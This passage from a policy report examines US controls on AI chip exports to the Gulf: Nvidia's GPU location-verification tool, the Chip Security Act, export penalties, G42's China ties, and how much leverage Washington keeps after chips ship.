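| BIS site visit | Missing or fake servers, if inspectors test them | Chips that leave after the visit |
| Outside audit | Gaps between purchase records, serial numbers and working GPUs | Collusion between the operator and its auditor |
| Inventory report | Losses the operator knows about and admits | A false report |
| Location check | A chip in the wrong country | Short moves and all rented access |
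| Customer records | Barred companies renting under their own names | Fronts with well-hidden owners |

These checks work best together. When Microsoft brings chips into the UAE without a licence, any regular count of them depends on Microsoft's own policy or on the IGAA.

### Checking a chip's location

Nvidia is using a free tool called Fleet Intelligence to combat GPU smuggling. On 30 November the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The tool combines data from the servers with measurements of how long messages take to travel, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

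The timing method uses the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond, to limit how far away a GPU can be. If a computer at a known site in Abu Dhabi gets a GPU's reply one millisecond after messaging it, the GPU is at most 100 kilometres away, since the signal travels both ways. A reply from a GPU in Beijing, about 6,000 kilometres away, would take at least 60 milliseconds. An operator can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem closer than it is. The reply must also carry a secret code that only that GPU can produce, or a nearby computer could answer in its place.

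Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Abu Dhabi from Doha or China, but not to detect a server being moved from Microsoft's hall to an unapproved company's hall next door, which could also break the rules.

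A smuggler can disconnect a GPU from the internet, so a GPU that stops responding has to be treated as a possible sign of diversion. In the Gulf, it might also be broken, without power or buried by a missile strike, and someone would have to visit the site to find out.

Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement. Its announcement doesn't cover Microsoft, which is a US company and not a neocloud, but it may cover Core42 and Humain. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the tool.

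### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. Options include location signals and periodic audits or inventories.

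The wording does not distinguish between chips that need a licence and chips that do not. If it became law unchanged, it would presumably apply to new chips that Microsoft sends to the UAE as an approved party. This would fill a gap that BIS left in July.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an operator could prepare for them. Rehman is a blogger with no legal background, but the replica servers make this a good point. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, so the department could fix the problem by choosing a stricter one.

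The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Fleet Intelligence is better evidence that Nvidia can do this, at least for rough location.

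Congressional leaders planned to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott agreed on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, says it was the first time he had signalled his support.

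The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips like the GB300's GPU to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also address remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines, so it has little direct effect on the Gulf.

The House text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is dated 8 December. The next day, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported that the bill would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern, and would cap total shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. The agency's short report does not mention location checks, so companies would need to check the bill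 itself for them. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it before any such duty could bind Microsoft.

### Penalties and the loss of licences

A person who wilfully violates US export controls can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose civil penalties without proving intent, up to about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

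The penalty for an unlicensed shipment can reach twice the shipment's value, so its effect on a company of Microsoft's size depends on how much was shipped. Four missing trays hold 16 GPUs worth roughly $460,000, which could bring a penalty of less than $1 million. An unlicensed shipment of 5,000 GPUs would be worth about $145 million and could bring a penalty of about $290 million. A penalty of that size is realistic, since BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising and that pending bills could raise them further.

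Even $290 million is small next to the $10 billion Gulf plan. BIS's power over future shipments is a stronger threat. It can suspend or revoke licences, refuse new ones, remove a company from the UAE list or issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in trade under the EAR.

A denial order against the whole of Microsoft is hard to imagine, because the US government depends on Microsoft's software. BIS would more plausibly restrict one subsidiary or one country. A denial order would be a disaster for Humain or G42, since each has built its plans around American chips. But it would also damage US relations with their governments, so either company might doubt that the US would issue one.

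### Whether exports keep Chinese suppliers out

Supporters of Gulf exports argue that the region will buy AI chips from someone, and that Washington should prefer Nvidia and Microsoft to Huawei. Data centres last for many years, and developers who write software for one company's chips find it hard to switch. Supporters conclude that refusing licences would lose the customer without making the US more secure.

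The best example for supporters of Gulf exports is G42, which cut back its Chinese ties as it sought American chips and Microsoft's investment. By contrast, in 2021 the UAE suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighter jets, partly because of conditions connected to Huawei's role in its telephone networks. Access to AI chips seems to have given Washington more influence than the jets did, at least over one company.

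The evidence that Huawei could have replaced Nvidia is much weaker. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for customers in China. The May 2025 agreement with the UAE envisaged 500,000 American chips a year. In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was offering Gulf buyers only a few thousand chips and had no deals. The United States could therefore have demanded more in return for its chips without much risk of losing the customer.

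Supporters can reply that Huawei's output will grow and that it is easier to win a customer before a rival has anything to sell. That is a reasonable argument for American exports in general, but it does not justify any particular quantity or relaxing the conditions.

Exports have not kept Chinese companies out of the Gulf either. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, while Microsoft's Saudi region was still marked "coming soon" at the end of November 2026. Saudi Arabia can buy from both the United States and China and has good reasons to. American exports change the behaviour of a company that needs the chips more than they change a country's choice of suppliers.

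### G42's links with China

Critics point out that G42 had extensive Chinese connections before its deal with Microsoft. It used Huawei equipment, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI during the Covid pandemic and held a stake in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restrictions on G42. G42 denied having ties to the Chinese government.

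G42 said it was removing Chinese hardware, and by February 2024 it said it had sold its Chinese investments. But Bloomberg later reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm in Sheikh Tahnoun's business network, had taken over the fund that held such investments. If so, people close to G42 kept a financial interest in China after G42 itself no longer held the investments.

A shareholding in ByteDance is not evidence that G42 would hand over GPUs, and there is no public proof that it has diverted any. The US government's decisions suggest that it considers the risk manageable but not negligible. It approved chips for G42, then gave the company only temporary permission to receive them without a licence.

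The critics' argument applies much less to a site that Microsoft owns and staffs. G42 can't send Microsoft's servers to anyone, and its partnership with Microsoft gives it no automatic right to enter the building. The argument is stronger where G42 receives the chips, runs the data hall or chooses the customers.

### Computing power and leverage abroad

Another objection is that every GPU in Abu Dhabi is one that an American data centre doesn't have. Microsoft's disclosed UAE total is tiny compared with large American projects, but the May agreement covers 500,000 chips a year. If they were all GB300s, a single year's supply would equal about 1.3 million to 1.9 million H100s, or a quarter to more than a third of what Epoch AI projects for the huge Stargate site in New Mexico in late 2028.

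Supporters of Gulf exports argue that the United States is short of electricity and building sites, so putting chips in the Gulf increases the computing power available to American companies. This holds if the chips would otherwise sit in a warehouse waiting for power, but not if chips are the scarcer item, because each one sent to the Gulf is then unavailable to a data centre elsewhere. American companies would keep control of much of the computing power because they run many of the planned Gulf data centres, but they would have to protect it in a region where Iran has attacked data centres.

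The critics' strongest argument is that the US has less leverage once the chips have shipped. Before a shipment, BIS can refuse permission until the buyer accepts its terms. Afterwards, the chips are in another country and subject to its laws, and Nvidia insists that they have no remote "kill switch". A host government could seize them in a crisis, even from Microsoft.

Chips age quickly. The GB300's GPU has twelve times the total processing performance of the A100, which Nvidia launched five years earlier. An operator that lost access to new models, spare parts and software support would fall behind within a few years. The United States therefore keeps some leverage over a Gulf country that wants the next generation of chips, but loses most of that leverage if the country urgently needs to use the chips it already has.

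Smaller, staged approvals would preserve more of that leverage than one large approval. Licences for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait can work this way. The approved-party route in the UAE has no quantity limit, so BIS can only threaten to remove a company's approval, which is a drastic step against a company it wants to help.

### What a Democratic Congress could change

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports all three chip bills. She also told the 3 December hearing that she wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and would fight for that in the next Congress (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Neither she nor the Democratic leadership appears to have announced a plan to repeal the UAE's July rule.

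Investigations have already started under the Republicans. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, and some senators want to summon Nvidia's board.

Warren would probably chair the committee that oversees export controls, and could use its hearings to ask why BIS promised MGX favourable treatment or how it vetted the companies on the UAE list. Democrats could also seek more money for BIS inspectors, or a law requiring BIS to tell Congress about large Gulf shipments. Scott's support for the chip bills suggests that stricter enforcement would attract Republican votes.

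Reversing the July rule would be much harder. President Trump could veto a bill, and an override needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Spending bills give Congress more bargaining power because the government needs them, but BIS would still decide individual licences.

If the defence bill becomes law in December with the Chip Security Act's one-year deadline intact, the Commerce Department will have until about the end of 2027 to choose the mechanism. The new Congress could then press the department to require unannounced inspections and location checks in the Gulf, including for chips that arrive without a licence.
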